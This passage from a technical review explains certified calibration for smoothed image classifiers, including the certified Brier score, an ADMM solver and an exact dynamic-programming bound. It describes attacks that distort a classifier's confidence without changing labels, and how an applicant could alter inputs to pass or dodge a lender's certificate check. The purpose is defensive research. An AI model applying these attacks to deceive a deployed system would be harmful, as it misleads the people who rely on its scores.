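Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that a partial guarantee still improves security. They accept this, but expect the false sense of safety to outweigh the gain. The second is that the methods are at an early stage and their users are experts who understand the limits. They answer that the results will also reach non-experts. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* implicitly offers a third reply, that a certificate still rules out a changed label if the attacker stays within the radius. But to rely on this, the lender has to know how much an applicant can falsify, which cannot be derived mathematically.

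The complaint about presentation matters more now that some methods need less computation, because "certified" can mean a 0.1% chance of error for each input, a 25% failure rate averaged over inputs, or a radius that rests on an unproven approximation.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate can help an attacker, because it shows where no label-changing input exists and so narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. If a lender printed the certified radius on each rejection letter, a dishonest applicant would know that any smaller falsification would not change the decision and could start with a larger one.

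## 2023 to 2025: from limits on confidence to limits on calibration

Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that a certified confidence may not match the probability of being correct. Suppose the lender predicts "repay" with confidence 0.90 for 1,000 applicants, each with a certified interval from 0.88 to 0.92, and 300 of them default. All the certificates are correct, but the lender priced the loans expecting 100 defaults.

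*Certified Calibration*, a 2023 workshop paper by Emde, Pinto and colleagues, extended certification from the confidence of individual predictions to calibration over a whole dataset. The full version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Both versions first show that an attacker can ruin calibration without changing any predicted label.

### Attacks that leave every label in place

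The attack of Galil and El-Yaniv uses the network's gradient to find a small change to the input that raises the confidence. The attacker applies this change if the prediction is wrong and the opposite change if it is correct, and so has to know the true labels. If a step would change the predicted label, the attacker shortens it and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, while correct predictions end up with less confidence and wrong ones with more.

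Emde and colleagues turned this into four attacks, which raise or lower the score of either the true class or the predicted class. The two that target the predicted class don't need the true labels. The table shows the calibration error in percent for a 50-layer network on ImageNet when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255, or two steps of brightness. The bins here hold equal numbers of predictions instead of having equal widths.

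| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the true class | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.72 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, prevents most of the damage, but the worst attack still raises the calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%. This network also has a larger error before any attack. Underconfidence appears to be the cause, because raising the network's confidence almost removes the error.

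Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, found similar damage when the attacker can only query the network and read its scores. Their attack lowered confidence on correct predictions and raised it on wrong ones for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100. The ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.606, while accuracy stayed at 88%. The attack needed a median of about 42 queries per image. These attacks are also hard to detect. One detector ranked images from an ordinary label attack above clean images 90% of the time, but did so 54% of the time for attacks that only lower confidence, which is close to guessing. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies the same kinds of attack to networks that classify graph nodes.

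These figures and the certified ones below are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, because the attacks on ImageNet limit the ℓ∞ norm and the certificates limit the ℓ2 norm. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.0, twelve times a typical certified radius of 0.25. The attacks also target ordinary networks, whereas the certificates cover smoothed ones. Obadinma and colleagues also ran ℓ2 attacks at a radius of 5, which had a similar but weaker effect. They found no significant difference in Kumar and colleagues' lower bound on confidence between attacked and original images, although the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell.

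### Two certificates for every input

Emde and colleagues bound calibration using two certificates for each input $x_n$ at radius $R$: the label guarantee, and the confidence guarantee with limits $l_n$ and $u_n$. Because the predicted label cannot change, its correctness $c_n$ stays the same under attack. The attacker can change only the confidence, and only between $l_n$ and $u_n$. Emde and colleagues take the stable label from Cohen and colleagues' votes and the limits from Kumar and colleagues' averaged scores. Other methods that supply both certificates, such as interval bound propagation, would also work.

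### The certified Brier score

The certified Brier score (CBS) is the largest top-label Brier score that the certified limits allow. With every $c_n$ fixed, the Brier score is an average of terms that each depend on a single confidence, so an attacker can maximize it by maximizing each term separately.

For a correct prediction the term is $(1-z_n)^2$, which grows as confidence falls, so it is largest at the lower limit. For a wrong prediction the term is $z_n^2$, which is largest at the upper limit. Over $N$ predictions this gives

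$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\;\sum_{n:\,c_n=1}(1-l_n)^2 \;+\; \sum_{n:\,c_n=0}u_n^2\;\right]$$

The 2025 paper states the theorem correctly, but its proof misprints the worst-case confidence of a correct prediction as 1. The 2023 version uses the lower limit on that confidence instead.

The table applies the formula to the five loans from the first example, using exact mean-only limits with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.05$. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded limits.

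| Applicant | Correct | Confidence | Certified interval | Worst confidence | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.926 | 0.0055 |
| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.860 | 0.0195 |
| C | no | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.892 | 0.7954 |
| D | yes | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.81 | 0.682 | 0.1009 |
| E | no | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.721 | 0.5196 |

The CBS is 0.288, compared with a Brier score of 0.244 for the unaltered applications. These intervals cannot give a smaller bound, because confidences at the worst limits would produce exactly this score. The lender's network may not be able to reach those limits, so its true worst-case score may be lower.

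The CBS is a proven bound apart from sampling error. Each of the two certificates has $\alpha = 0.001$, so on average at most two test inputs in 1,000 have a false certificate, and each such input can add at most $1/N$ to the score. If the CBS covers half of the test inputs, the true worst case exceeds it by at most about 0.004 on average.

The Brier score can rise while calibration stays the same, so Emde and colleagues went too far in 2023 when they argued that, with fixed labels, any change in the score reflects calibration alone. Suppose a model makes ten predictions with confidence 0.9, nine of them correct, and ten with confidence 0.6, six of them correct. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.165. If an attacker moves all 20 confidences to 0.75, the model is still perfectly calibrated, because 15 of the 20 predictions are correct, but its Brier score rises to 0.1875.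 The score rises because the model's confidences are now less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How the score grows with the radius

Emde and colleagues computed the CBS for the networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, using mean-only limits and 100,000 noisy copies per image. At a radius of 0.25, the CBS was about 100% higher than at radius zero for lightly smoothed networks, but less than 50% higher for heavily smoothed ones. The heavily smoothed networks had a worse (higher) CBS at radius zero, so they outperformed the lightly smoothed ones only at large radii.

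This pattern arises because heavily smoothed networks have narrower intervals. For a correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and $R = 0.25$, the lower limit is 0.61 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.85 at $\sigma = 1$. The largest squared error therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.15 with light smoothing, but only to 0.02 with heavy smoothing.

When the CBS doubles, some of the increase comes from the looseness of the mean-only limits, so an attacker may not be able to double the Brier score. For the earlier applicant whose noisy copies score 0.6 or 1.0, a correct prediction has a squared error of 0.04. At $R = \sigma$, the mean-only limit allows a squared error of up to 0.32, but the distribution-based limit allows up to 0.11.

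### The certified calibration error

Emde and colleagues define the certified calibration error (CCE) as the largest binned ECE that an attacker can cause by changing every input in the dataset by up to $R$. With $\bar z$ as the smoothed confidence, it is

$$\text{CCE} = \max_{\|\gamma_1\|_2 \le R,\;\dots,\;\|\gamma_N\|_2 \le R} \text{ECE}\bigl(\bar z(x_1+\gamma_1),\,\dots,\,\bar z(x_N+\gamma_N)\bigr)$$

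It is harder to compute than the CBS because the ECE doesn't split into one term per prediction. Multiplying out the bin sizes gives

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\;\sum_{n \in B_m}(c_n - z_n)\;\right|$$

A correct prediction contributes a positive gap, $1 - z_n$, and a wrong one contributes a negative gap, $-z_n$. Obadinma and colleagues note that the ECE can understate miscalibration because these gaps cancel within a bin.

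#### Why the worst Brier score can hide the worst ECE

In an example with two predictions and bins of width 0.1, the first prediction is correct, with a certified interval from 0.55 to 0.70, and the second is wrong, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.58. The Brier score is largest when the first confidence is 0.55 and the second is 0.58. Both confidences then fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where their gaps of 0.45 and −0.58 largely cancel, so the ECE is 0.13/2 = 0.065.

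If the attacker raises the first confidence to 0.60, that prediction moves into the next bin. The gaps of 0.40 and −0.58 now count separately, and the ECE is 0.98/2 = 0.49. The Brier score drops from 0.269 to 0.248 because the correct prediction now has a higher confidence. An attacker who wants a high ECE therefore tries to keep right and wrong predictions in separate bins, even if that means improving some of the predictions.

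The five loans show the same effect with bins of width 0.2. The confidences that make the Brier score worst give an ECE of 0.216, slightly below its unaltered value of 0.22. The certified intervals allow an ECE as high as 0.39. An attacker reaches this value by moving C just below 0.80, D up to 0.80, A and B to their lower limits, and E to its upper limit, which puts all the correct predictions in the upper bin and all the wrong ones in the lower bin.

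When the intervals are wide enough, the conflict between the two measures disappears. Suppose confidence can take any value from $1/K$ to 1, where $K$ is the number of classes, and a share $q$ of the predictions is correct. Obadinma and colleagues showed that the largest ECE comes from giving every correct prediction confidence $1/K$ and every wrong one confidence 1. These are also the worst values for the Brier score. The correct predictions have a gap of $1 - 1/K$ and the wrong ones a gap of 1, so the ECE is

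$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For the CIFAR-100 network they attacked, this is 0.99, well above the 0.606 that their attack reached.

#### A simple upper bound

Although the worst Brier confidences may not maximize the ECE, the CBS still yields a proven bound on it. Removing the cancellation inside the bins can only make the ECE larger, so the ECE is never more than the average size of the gaps, $|c_n - z_n|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the Brier score. Hence

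$$\text{CCE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\left[\;\sum_{n:\,c_n=1}(1-l_n) + \sum_{n:\,c_n=0}u_n\;\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{CBS}}$$

For the two predictions above, the first bound is 0.515 and the second is 0.519, both close to the true maximum of 0.49. For the five loans, the bounds are 0.43 and 0.54, and the true maximum is 0.39.

These bounds do not depend on the bins, but they can be very loose for a well-calibrated model. If a model gives ten predictions a confidence of 0.8 and eight are correct, its ECE is 0, but the average gap between confidence and correctness is 0.32 even without an attack. A tighter figure requires searching over both the confidences and the bins. Emde and colleagues do this with a numerical solver, which returns an estimate.

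The solver searches over the certified intervals, not over actual perturbations. Emde and colleagues prove that the two searches have the same maximum, assuming that the intervals are tight, so that some perturbation can produce each allowed combination of confidences. If a network cannot reach its limits, the maximum over the intervals is an upper bound on the CCE as defined.

### Inputs without a certified label

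Emde and colleagues evaluate calibration at radius $R$ only on inputs whose labels they can certify at $R$. They explain in their 2023 paper that the confidence is not well defined when the smoothed classifier abstains, and that they want to measure how reliable the confidences are when it makes a prediction. Certified accuracy instead counts inputs whose labels cannot be certified at $R$ as errors.

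The set of evaluated inputs therefore shrinks as the radius grows. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with $\sigma = 0.25$, about two thirds of the correctly classified images drop out by radius 0.75. Increasing the radius widens the intervals, which raises the CBS, but it also removes the inputs with the least stable labels, which may lower it. A curve of CBS against radius mixes the two effects. Networks with different noise levels also have different evaluated sets, so light and heavy smoothing are compared on different sets of images.

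To separate the effects, Emde and colleagues also plotted the certified Brier score (CBS) for a fixed set of CIFAR-10 images whose labels were certified at every radius shown. The score was much lower on these images and changed little at small and medium radii. The images with the most stable labels therefore have the best CBS, and a result for them is weak evidence about the rest.

For the Brier score, the lender can compute a bound that includes every applicant. Let $p$ be the smoothed score of the true class, and suppose the classifier predicts the class with the highest smoothed score. If the prediction is correct, its squared error is $(1-p)^2$. If it is wrong, the predicted class has a score of at most $1-p$, so the squared error is at most $(1-p)^2$. Replacing $p$ with its certified lower limit therefore bounds the error for every input, even if the predicted label could change. For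 example, suppose an applicant who will repay has an average "repay" score of 0.55. At $R = \sigma/2$ the mean-only lower limit is 0.35, so the predicted label could change, but the squared error cannot exceed $0.65^2 = 0.42$.

The ECE has no such shortcut, because a changed label also changes the accuracy of a bin. The lender can still allow for the worst by adding $1/N$ for each input that it left out, where $N$ now counts all inputs. If the evaluated inputs are a share $s$ of the dataset, the ECE over all of them is at most

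$$s \cdot \text{CCE} + (1-s)$$

With a CCE of 0.20 on 80% of the applications, the lender can guarantee an ECE of at most 0.36 over the whole portfolio.

A lender might let the model decide only applications with certified labels and send the rest to a loan officer. The calibration guarantee does not fully cover this arrangement, because the evaluated set comes from unaltered applications, while in use the lender certifies applications that may already have been altered. An applicant whose certified radius is just below $R$ could alter the application so that it passes the check, and a different alteration could push another application below $R$ and send it to the loan officer. An attacker can then influence which loans the model decides, as well as its confidence on each.

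### When votes and averages disagree

Emde and colleagues take the label from votes but the confidence from averaged scores, so the two can refer to different classes even when the vote is stable. Both methods choose "repay", for example, if it scores 0.6 on 90% of an applicant's noisy copies and 0 on the rest, because it then wins 90% of the votes and has an average score of 0.54.

At $R = \sigma$ the vote certificate holds because "repay" keeps at least 61% of the votes, but the average score for "repay" could fall to 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.37. "Default" would then average 0.63, and the lender would report the label "repay" with the confidence for "default".

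Whether the bounds still hold depends on which limits the lender uses. The mean-only formula gives a lower upper limit to a class with a lower average, so the leading class's upper limit also covers any class that overtakes it. For this applicant, that limit is 0.86, well above 0.63. With this formula, the CBS is still valid for the numbers the lender reports, even if the label and confidence refer to different classes.

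The distribution-based limits can fail. They put the average for "repay" between 0.37 and 0.59, but the largest class average could be 0.63. If the applicant defaults, the prediction "repay" is wrong, and the CBS allows a squared error of at most $0.59^2 = 0.35$ when the actual error could reach $0.63^2 = 0.40$.

The lender can avoid this in two ways. It can define the confidence as the average score of the class that won the vote, so that the limits for that class always apply. The reported confidence may then fall below one half, as it could for this applicant. Or it can follow Kumar and colleagues and take the label from the averages too, certifying the label only if its average score stays above one half or its average margin stays positive. This applicant would then have no certified label at $R = \sigma$, and the application would drop out of the evaluated set.

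## 2025: computing the worst-case calibration error

Emde and colleagues estimate the certified calibration error (CCE), the largest binned ECE that an attacker can cause, by searching the certified intervals with a numerical solver. They call the result the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE).

### Why the binned error is hard to maximize

The ECE changes gradually as long as every confidence stays in its bin. For example, moving one of $N$ confidences by 0.01 changes the ECE by at most $0.01/N$. The ECE can jump when a confidence crosses a bin edge.

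*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs that can be applied to loans. Suppose a model gives two applicants a default probability of 0.5 each, and one of them defaults. Half the applicants with this prediction default, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Then suppose the probability falls to 0.499 for the applicant who repays and rises to 0.501 for the one who defaults. The two predictions are no longer equal, and each is 0.499 away from its outcome, so the ECE without bins rises from 0 to 0.499.

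With equal-width bins, the binned ECE depends on the number of bins. An odd number puts 0.5 in the middle of a bin, so the applicants stay together and the binned ECE is 0. An even number puts a bin edge at 0.5, which separates them, and the binned ECE is 0.499. The example uses the probability of one fixed class, but the top-label ECE jumps in the same way. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a 2025 survey, also describes the ECE as highly discontinuous in the predictions.

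A single crossing moves one example's gap between correctness and confidence from one bin's total to another's, which changes the ECE by at most $2/N$, a small amount in a large dataset. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared the binned ECE of pretrained image classifiers with a smoothed version that has no jumps. The two stayed close, so the jumps may do little harm in ordinary use. But those classifiers were not under attack, and an attacker can choose thousands of crossings at once.

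The jumps also cause optimization methods that follow the slope to fail. If the gaps in a bin add up to a positive number, the model is underconfident there, and the ECE rises when any confidence in the bin falls. The slope is the same for every prediction in the bin, right or wrong, so it doesn't show that moving a wrong prediction one bin higher might raise the ECE more.

Trying every arrangement is also infeasible, because if each of 2,000 predictions can reach just two bins, there are $2^{2000}$ ways to distribute them. Fillioux and colleagues avoid this by considering only predictions that cannot leave their bin.

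### The mixed-integer program

The ECE links the bin a prediction falls in to its confidence there. Emde and colleagues separate the two, which produces a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with both whole-number and continuous variables.

The assignment $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if prediction $n$ falls in bin $m$, and 0 otherwise. The variable $z_{n,m}$ is the confidence that prediction $n$ would have in bin $m$. Each prediction needs a separate confidence for each bin because the value that most increases the calibration error in one bin usually lies outside the next. With 7,000 predictions and 15 bins, the program has 105,000 variables of each kind.

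The label certificate fixes the correctness $c_n$, so prediction $n$ has a gap of $c_n - z_{n,m}$ in bin $m$. Adding up the gaps of the predictions assigned to bin $m$ gives that bin's total, $T_m = \sum_n (c_n - z_{n,m})\,a_{n,m}$. The program maximizes

$$\frac{|T_1| + |T_2| + \dots + |T_M|}{N}$$

If the assignments describe the bins correctly, this is the ordinary binned ECE. Three constraints make sure that they do.

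The first puts every prediction in exactly one bin:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_{n,m} = 1 \quad \text{for every } n$$

The second keeps each confidence inside both the certified interval, from $l_n$ to $u_n$, and the bin, from $L_m$ to $U_m$:

$$\max(l_n, L_m) \;\le\; z_{n,m} \;\le\; \min(u_n, U_m)$$

No number satisfies this condition for a bin outside the certified interval, so Emde and colleagues set $z_{n,m}$ to 0 as a placeholder. The third constraint then requires $a_{n,m} = 0$, which rules out the assignment. Without this constraint, a correct prediction could be assigned to a bin outside its interval and counted there with an impossible gap of 1.

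### Two predictions in three bins

Emde and colleagues illustrate the program with two predictions and three bins of equal width. The first prediction is correct with confidence 0.23, and the second is wrong with confidence 0.78. They describe a problem with two classes, where a top-label confidence could not be as low as 0.23 because the minimum is 0.5, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

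| Prediction | Certified interval | Lower bin (0 to 0.33) | Middle bin (0.33 to 0.67) | Upper bin (0.67 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.6 | out of reach |
| Second, wrong | 0.5 to 0.9 | out of reach | 0.5 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.9 |

Before any attack, the gaps are 0.77 and −0.78. They belong to different bins, so the ECE is (0.77 + 0.78)/2 = 0.775. The constraints allow four assignments, and we can find the worst confidences for each one by hand.

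| First prediction | Second prediction | Worst gaps | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower bin | middle bin | 0.90 and −0.67 | 0.78 |
| lower bin | upper bin | 0.90 and −0.90 | 0.90 |
| middle bin | middle bin | 0.40 and −0.67 | 0.13 |
| middle bin | upper bin | 0.67 and −0.90 | 0.78 |

The maximum is 0.90, with confidences of 0.1 and 0.9.

The paper prints the second prediction's gaps as 0.6 and 0.78, without their minus signs. This does not affect the maximum here because the two predictions fall in different bins. It would matter if both fell in the middle bin, where, with confidences of 0.45 and 0.60, the unsigned gaps would give an ECE of (0.55 + 0.60)/2 = 0.575 instead of the correct |0.55 − 0.60|/2 = 0.025.

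The example is also easy because the same confidences maximize both the ECE and the Brier score. Whenever the confidences that maximize the Brier score leave no bin with both right and wrong predictions, the gaps don't cancel within any bin. The ECE then equals their average size, which is its upper limit, so no further search is needed.

### The ADMM solver

For larger problems, Emde and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It breaks an optimization problem into simpler parts, works on them in turn and gradually makes their solutions match.

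#### Replacing the yes-or-no assignments

Gradient steps need variables that can change by small amounts, and an assignment can only be 0 or 1. Wu and Ghanem (2016), in *ℓp-Box ADMM*, found a way around this. They describe a list of $d$ yes-or-no values by two continuous conditions:

$$a \in \{0,1\}^d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a \in [0,1]^d \;\text{ and }\; \left\|a - \tfrac12\right\|_2^2 = \tfrac{d}{4}$$

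The first condition puts $a$ in a box, and the second puts it on a sphere around the box's centre. Inside the box, each entry differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2, so the squared distance from the centre is at most $d/4$, with equality only if every entry is 0 or 1. With two entries, the box is a square and the sphere is a circle through its corners, so they meet only at the four corners.

Wu and Ghanem call this a replacement rather than a relaxation because it permits exactly the same solutions as before. A relaxation would keep only the box, and the user would have to round the final answer. During the search, however, a prediction's assignment can be fractional, such as 60% in one bin and 40% in another.

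#### What happens in each round

The solver keeps two copies of the assignments, $q_1$ inside the box and $q_2$ on the sphere, and one copy of the confidences, $g$, inside their limits. It then measures five violations, which must all shrink to zero.

| Violation | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| $a - q_1$ | assignments between 0 and 1 |
| $a - q_2$ | assignments on the sphere |
| $\sum_m a_{n,m} - 1$ | exactly one bin per prediction |
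| total assignment to bins out of reach | no impossible bins |
| $z - g$ | confidences within their limits |

Writing these violations as $r_1$ to $r_5$, and $T_m$ again for the total gap in bin $m$, the solver minimizes

$$-\bigl(|T_1| + |T_2| + \dots + |T_M|\bigr) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\lambda_i\cdot r_i + \frac{\rho_i}{2}\|r_i\|_2^2\right)$$

The first term rewards a high ECE. The others penalize violations, with penalty strengths $\rho_i$ and multipliers $\lambda_i$ that build up as long as a violation persists. One round has four steps:

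1. Take a gradient step on the assignments $a$.
2. Take a gradient step on the confidences $z$, using the new assignments.
3. Move each copy to the nearest point that satisfies its own condition, allowing for the current multiplier.
4. Add $\rho_i r_i$ to each multiplier $\lambda_i$.

The third step is easy because each copy has only one condition to satisfy. For the box and the confidence limits, the solver replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. For the sphere, it rescales the distance from the centre.

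The penalty strengths also grow by a small percentage each round. If they grow too fast, they overwhelm the ECE term before the assignments have settled, and the solver can diverge.

#### Starting points and running time

The starting values of the assignments affected the result more than any other setting. Spreading every prediction evenly over all the bins, with each assignment at $1/M$, worked much better than putting each prediction in the bin that contains its starting confidence. The latter is already a valid assignment, so it starts at a corner of the box, which is probably hard to leave. From the even start, Emde and colleagues found higher values for some bins after 500 rounds and values very near zero or one after 3,000.

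The paper recommends two runs, one with the confidences starting at their unattacked values and one with them starting at the values that give the worst Brier score. The user then keeps the larger result.

The highest ECE often appears well before the solver has converged. After every round, the method therefore copies the current solution, moves the copy to the nearest solution that meets all the constraints, and calculates its ECE. It returns the highest ECE found in any round.

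In the experiments, the solver always converged in under 3,000 rounds. It took less than two minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card for 7,000 certified predictions and 15 bins. The work per round grows in proportion to $N \times M$ because most entries in the program's matrices are zero.

#### What convergence proves

ADMM is proven to converge to the best solution on convex problems, where any local optimum is also a global one. This problem is not convex, because the sphere is a curved surface without its interior and the ECE term multiplies assignments by confidences. *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2015) gives conditions under which ADMM still converges, but the point it reaches may not be the maximum. Wu and Ghanem say that their method does not guarantee a global solution. Their convergence proof covers quadratic objectives and shows convergence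 only to a local solution.

### Comparison with two simpler methods

Emde and colleagues compared the solver with two other ways of searching the same intervals. The first takes the confidences that give the worst Brier score and calculates their ECE. The second uses gradient ascent on a smooth approximation of the ECE.

The imitation comes from Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, who designed it for tuning the training of networks. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin, with shares that add up to 1:

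$$o(z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{w z + b}{\tau}\right)$$

The constants $w$ and $b$ encode the bin edges, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply membership changes at an edge. Each prediction counts toward a bin's totals in proportion to its membership in that bin, so the totals change smoothly as a confidence moves across an edge. Bohdal and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$. At that temperature, a confidence 0.01 above an edge belongs 73% to the upper bin and 27% to the lower one, and a confidence 0.05 above the edge belongs 99.3% to the upper bin.

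The smoothing therefore removes the jump, but the slope carries information about the next bin only for predictions very close to the edge. This may be why the method depended so heavily on its starting point in Emde and colleagues' tests. They concluded that gradient ascent did not explore enough of the possible solutions.

The comparison used Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks, with limits on confidence based only on the mean. The CIFAR-10 tests used 2,000 predictions with certified labels, and the ImageNet tests used 500 test images. ADMM gave a higher ACCE than gradient ascent throughout, by up to about 0.2. After a search over settings, gradient ascent gave a higher ACCE than the confidences with the worst Brier score.

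ADMM outperformed gradient ascent with less tuning. Emde and colleagues tried 2,000 settings per problem for gradient ascent and 259 to 1,560 for ADMM. A single ADMM setting used on every problem did at least as well as the best of the 2,000 gradient ascent settings in 17 of 19 cases.

All three methods return confidences inside the certified intervals, so none of their results can exceed the true maximum calibration error over those intervals. The highest result is the closest to that maximum, but the maximum was unknown, so how close ADMM came to it is also unknown. A lender that relied on gradient ascent could have reported a worst-case calibration error of 0.3 when the intervals allowed at least 0.5.

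At large radii, the three methods gave nearly the same answer. Emde and colleagues conjecture that once the intervals are wide enough, the confidences that give the worst ECE also give the worst Brier score. Obadinma and colleagues' result for unrestricted confidences supports this.

### Is the ACCE a proven bound?

Emde and colleagues describe the ACCE as an "empirical, approximate certificate". It involves two separate approximations, and they push the number in opposite directions.

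The solver can fall short. Every solution that meets the constraints has an ECE no larger than the maximum over the intervals, so a solver that stops early, or at a local peak, reports too little. The intervals, on the other hand, can allow too much, because a particular network may be unable to reach its limits. In symbols,

$$\text{ACCE} \;\le\; \text{maximum over the intervals} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{CCE} \;\le\; \text{maximum over the intervals}$$

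Neither inequality says how the ACCE compares with the CCE.

The five loans show how the ACCE can be too low. The intervals at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.05$ allow an ECE of 0.387. A solver that started from the worst Brier confidences and failed to improve on them would report 0.216. If the lender's network can reach the limits of its intervals, an attacker could cause an error about 1.8 times the reported one.

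The opposite case is a classifier that gives "repay" a score of 0.80 for every application, when eight of ten applicants repay. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and no perturbation can change its output, so the CCE is 0. The mean-only limits for the same noise and radius are 0.74 and 0.85, because they are computed for the worst possible network. With bins of width 0.2, the ECE is largest over these intervals when the eight correct predictions are at 0.74, in one bin, and the two wrong ones are at 0.85, in the next. A perfect solver would therefore return (8 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.85)/10 = 0.38 instead of 0.

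Emde and colleagues' proof that the program's maximum equals the CCE requires limits that are tight for the network in question, but Kumar and colleagues' limits are tight only in the sense that some network reaches them.

When Emde and colleagues later compared trained models, they ran ADMM 16 times for each model and kept the largest value. Repeating the runs makes it less likely that the result falls far below the true maximum, but it is still an estimate. The ACCE is therefore not an upper bound on the damage an attack could do, and it is not a guaranteed lower bound either, because it does not come from a real attack.

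### An exact answer from sign patterns

The following elementary argument, which Emde and colleagues do not use, avoids the solver's shortfall by giving the exact maximum over the intervals.

The difficulty comes from the absolute value around each bin's total. For any number $g$, the absolute value $|g|$ is the larger of $g$ and $-g$. So we can give each bin a sign $s_m$, either +1 or −1, and replace the absolute value by $s_m$ times the total. The right choice of signs gives the ECE, and any other choice gives less. If $m(n)$ is the bin that prediction $n$ falls in, then

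$$\max_{z}\,\text{ECE} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{s}\;\max_{z}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_{m(n)}\,(c_n - z_n)$$

For a fixed pattern of signs, the sum has one independent term per prediction, so the best bin and confidence can be chosen for each prediction separately. The best confidence is the lowest one allowed in a bin with a plus sign and the highest one allowed in a bin with a minus sign.

With $M$ bins there are $2^M$ patterns, and there are eight patterns for Emde and colleagues' two predictions. We calculate the best sum for each pattern and keep the largest.

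| Signs (lower, middle, upper) | First prediction's best term | Second prediction's best term | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| + + − | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| + − + | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| + − − | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| − + + | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.08 |
| − + − | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| − − + | −0.40 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| − − − | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The largest value is 0.90, as before. Two patterns reach it because the middle bin is empty in the worst case, so its sign makes no difference.

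The five loans can reach only three of their five bins: 0.4 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1. The best pattern has a minus sign for the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 and a plus sign for the one above it. The terms are then:

| Applicant | Correct | Chosen bin | Confidence | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 to 1 | 0.926 | 0.074 |
| B | yes | 0.8 to 1 | 0.860 | 0.140 |
| C | no | 0.6 to 0.8 | just under 0.80 | 0.800 |
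| D | yes | 0.8 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| E | no | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.721 | 0.721 |

They add up to 1.935, and dividing by 5 gives 0.387. The highest ECE from any other pattern is 0.34. Applicant C's confidence can get arbitrarily close to 0.80 but can't reach it, so 0.387 is strictly a limit that the ECE approaches.

For 15 bins there are 32,768 patterns. Checking every bin for every prediction under each pattern takes about $2^M \times N \times M$ steps, where $M$ is the number of bins and $N$ the number of predictions. With 7,000 predictions that is 3.4 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a minute. Fewer patterns are enough if the confidence can never fall in some of the bins. In the lender's two-class problem, the confidence is never below 0.5, so only 8 of the 15 bins matter and 256 patterns are enough.

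Checking only some of the patterns gives a value that may be too low, as ADMM does. Checking all of them gives a proven upper bound on the CCE, apart from sampling error in the certified limits. The argument requires fixed bin edges. If the bins hold equal numbers of predictions, the edges move with the confidences, so each prediction's bin is no longer independent of the others.

#### Avoiding the exponential growth

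Each extra bin doubles the number of patterns, so 30 bins would produce about a billion. But most of this work is repetitive, because a simple rule determines the best choice for each prediction.

A correct prediction gains most in the lowest plus bin it can reach. If it can reach none, it loses least at its upper confidence limit. A wrong prediction gains most in the highest minus bin it can reach, and otherwise loses least at its lower limit. So the only bin that matters for a correct prediction is the first plus bin at or above the one containing its lower limit. For a wrong prediction, it is the last minus bin at or below the one containing its upper limit.

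A program can therefore assign the signs from the lowest bin to the highest. At each bin, it needs to store only the best sum so far for each possible pair of positions of the latest plus bin and the latest minus bin. Giving a bin a plus sign settles the terms of the correct predictions that depend on the next plus bin. Giving it a minus sign settles the terms of the wrong predictions whose reach ended before that bin, since their last minus bin can no longer change. The program settles the remaining terms after the last bin.

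This technique, called dynamic programming, finds the same maximum in about $N \times M^2$ steps. For 7,000 predictions, that is about 1.6 million steps with 15 bins and 70 million with 100 bins.

### Bin edges can inflate an exact bound

Tighter limits on confidence bring the exact maximum closer to the CCE, but a bin edge inside the interval can undo the benefit. For the flat classifier with a score of 0.80, the distribution-based limits from 100,000 noisy copies are 0.791 and 0.802. This interval is about a tenth as wide as the mean-only one, but the exact maximum falls only from 0.38 to 0.33. Because the interval contains the bin edge at 0.80, the calculation can still put all the correct predictions on one side of the edge and all the wrong ones on the other.

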